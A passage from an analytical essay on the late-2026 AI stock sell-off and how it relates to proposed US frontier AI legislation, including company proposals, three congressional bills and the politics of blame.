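AI shares rose again after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Even so, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The recovery continued into December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), but AI shares fell again on Friday 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) links the fall to reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Investors also learned that Nvidia was expected to file its quarterly report late.

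| Close of trading | Nasdaq | Below October record | S&P 500 | Below October record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 24,315 | 12% | 7,354 | 6% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | 18% | 6,910 | 12% |
| 1 December | 24,800 | 10% | 7,404 | 5% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12% | 7,297 | 7% |

The Nasdaq was still in a market correction in early December, but the S&P 500 was not. Some AI stocks had fallen much further than either index. Nvidia was roughly 34% below its record on 1 December, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026), and lost another 7.8% on 4 December. Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years. Shortly before the close on 4 December, Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that more companies in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen, so the losses were concentrated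 in technology.

Spending had not fallen with share prices. The hyperscalers usually revise their spending plans when they report quarterly results, so their plans from late October were still the latest full set. After the election, Ives still expected the big technology companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027, but now thought spending growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

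The companies that finance weaker builders showed signs of caution. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some neocloud projects, and Nvidia promised to be "disciplined and selective" about financing its customers. If an investment bust comes, it may well start with the neoclouds, as Ramzanali expects.

The wider economy was also holding up fairly well. In November, employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, but unemployment was 4%, the lowest since January 2025. Few voters had lost a job because AI shares fell.

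### The proposals that followed

In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

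On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding one. OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of ten means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

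A limit on ability would cover a dangerous model even if its training stayed under Ellen's cap on compute, but ability is hard to measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected developers to respond with more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, because it can make a model more capable without improving its predictions.

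Congress had three major proposals by 4 December, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would do:

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, revised version | No binding federal safety standards |
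| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

These proposals address frontier development far more directly than most of Ramzanali's programme. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement resembles Ellen's approval before sale, and both could miss a model that a company keeps for its own use. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies would be more likely to find such a model.

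A weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, those measures would begin around the end of 2028. If Trump vetoed any of the three bills, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, so supporters would need many Republican votes.

After earlier crashes, lawmakers mostly regulated whatever people blamed for their losses, which in this case would be neocloud debt, Nvidia's deals with its customers or the accounts of AI companies. The main provisions of all three proposals instead deal with dangerous models. This is good evidence that the demand for the proposals did not come from the market, as the events of July and September also suggest.

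### Who used the falls as an argument

It is hard to find a lawmaker who cited falling share prices as a reason to pass frontier AI rules faster. Most of the people who made political use of the falls opposed restrictions.

Within hours of the stock market fall on 5 November, which investors linked to fears that newly elected Democrats could restrict AI, Trump said voters should blame themselves (Berkowitz, *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*, 2026). Almost three weeks later, after a larger fall, he was still blaming the election result. "This is their fault," he said of the Democrats, adding "I wasn't on the ballot" (The Daily Boulder, *'This Is Their Fault,' 'I Wasn’t on the Ballot'*, 2026). The Patriot Post, a conservative website, also blamed Democrats, accusing them of stoking fear of data centres (*Data Center Opposition Leads to Stock Market Selloff*,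 2026).

On 4 November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wrote that her party should start with "a pause on advanced AI development", new regulation and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Shares plunged the next day. Rossmann (2026), in *Arizona Rep. Ansari Accused Of Tanking Shaky Stock Market With Tweet*, says the post helped fuel the sell-off, but also reports analysts' warnings against blaming the fall on one post. The analysts are surely right, because the election results were much bigger news and one representative cannot set her party's agenda.

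None of this shows that anyone dropped or softened a frontier AI bill because of the market. The closest case is the White House's 12 November advice on limiting liability for cybersecurity incidents, but the administration gave a different reason for it. Amodei, Altman and Brockman called for more oversight after the market first fell, when their companies had good reason to reassure investors. But company leaders can propose rules without expecting Congress to pass them soon, so their statements are weak evidence of how they would lobby in a long slump.

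### How expected rules could cause a correction

Ellen and Ramzanali treat a crash as an event that comes first and makes new rules possible. The fall of 5 November suggests that the order can also be reversed. Share prices depend on the cash investors expect companies to generate, so they can fall as soon as a costly rule becomes more likely, long before Congress votes.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that strict limits on data centres would cut a chipmaker's value by 40%, and that an election raises the chance of such limits from 10% to 35%. If the chipmaker would be worth 1 without limits, its expected value falls from 1 − 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.96 to 1 − 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.86. This is a drop of about 10%, close to Nvidia's fall on 5 November. If the limits then passed, the shares would fall another 30%. If a Trump veto ended any chance of limits, the shares would rise by 16%.

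The effect depends on what the rule costs. A law that requires safety tests might reduce the same company's value by 1% or less, so its share price would barely move even if the law were certain to pass. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow could reduce the company's value much more, because developers might need fewer new chips. Supporters of frontier AI rules therefore cannot assume that investors will ignore every bill because testing is cheap.

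Expected rules can also slow frontier AI before they take effect, even if investors still believe in the technology. If lenders think that a town or a state will stop a data centre, they will charge more to finance it or refuse to lend. Ives's forecast that companies would drop at least 80 data centres relied on political obstacles, most of which did not yet exist.

A fall in share prices can also hurt supporters of AI rules by making a bill less popular. If investors then decide that the bill will fail, prices recover, and opponents could point to the recovery as proof that the bill had been the problem. Politicians have responded to falling markets before. The House did so over the bank rescue in 2008, and in April 2025 Trump suspended many of his new tariffs days after share prices tumbled.

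### Whether voters would blame lawmakers

Lawmakers could be blamed for a crash that follows their AI bills even if the bills had little to do with it. The new Congress will probably debate AI rules for months. If AI companies miss their revenue targets or a neocloud goes bankrupt in that time, Trump could readily blame the bills for the crash. Union pension funds also own technology shares, and Rossmann reports that Democratic operatives fear Republicans could use the funds' losses in the 2028 campaign. Rossmann doesn't name the operatives, so this is thin evidence of what the party thinks, but the attack would be an obvious one.

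Voters may not accept it. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress when the shares fell (Fiallo, 2026, *Trump, 80, Spews Delusional Reason Markets Are Tanking*). In most of the large crises Dagher studied, the politicians in power lost office, and American voters usually hold the president's party responsible for the economy. Many people who voted against data centres would also see fewer data centres as a success. Divided government makes the outcome harder to predict, since each party can say the other was in charge.

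The blame would matter most for Ellen's plan, which relies on the public turning against AI companies after a crash. If voters thought Congress had caused their losses, the companies could present themselves as victims. In Scherer's terms, that is an argument from worthiness, and it would also strengthen the companies' case for a bailout.

Sponsors of frontier AI bills could make the accusation harder to believe by recruiting Republican co-sponsors and by keeping rules on dangerous models separate from limits on data centre construction, which investors seem to fear more. Keeping them separate conflicts with the advice to attach frontier rules to a larger bill, if that bill restricts data centres. Sponsors could also say publicly, before any vote, that AI shares might fall because of debt, interest rates or weak revenue. OpenAI's missed target was a good opportunity to say this, because none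 of the three proposals had become law.

All of this happened in the first two months of a correction, while spending plans were intact and unemployment was low. Voters elected the new Congress before the November falls, so the election is not evidence of how people vote after losing money on AI. A long investment bust would put the companies, their workers and the government under pressures that none of them faced that autumn. The hyperscalers' results in early 2027 will be a better guide to whether a bust has begun than another week of falling share prices.
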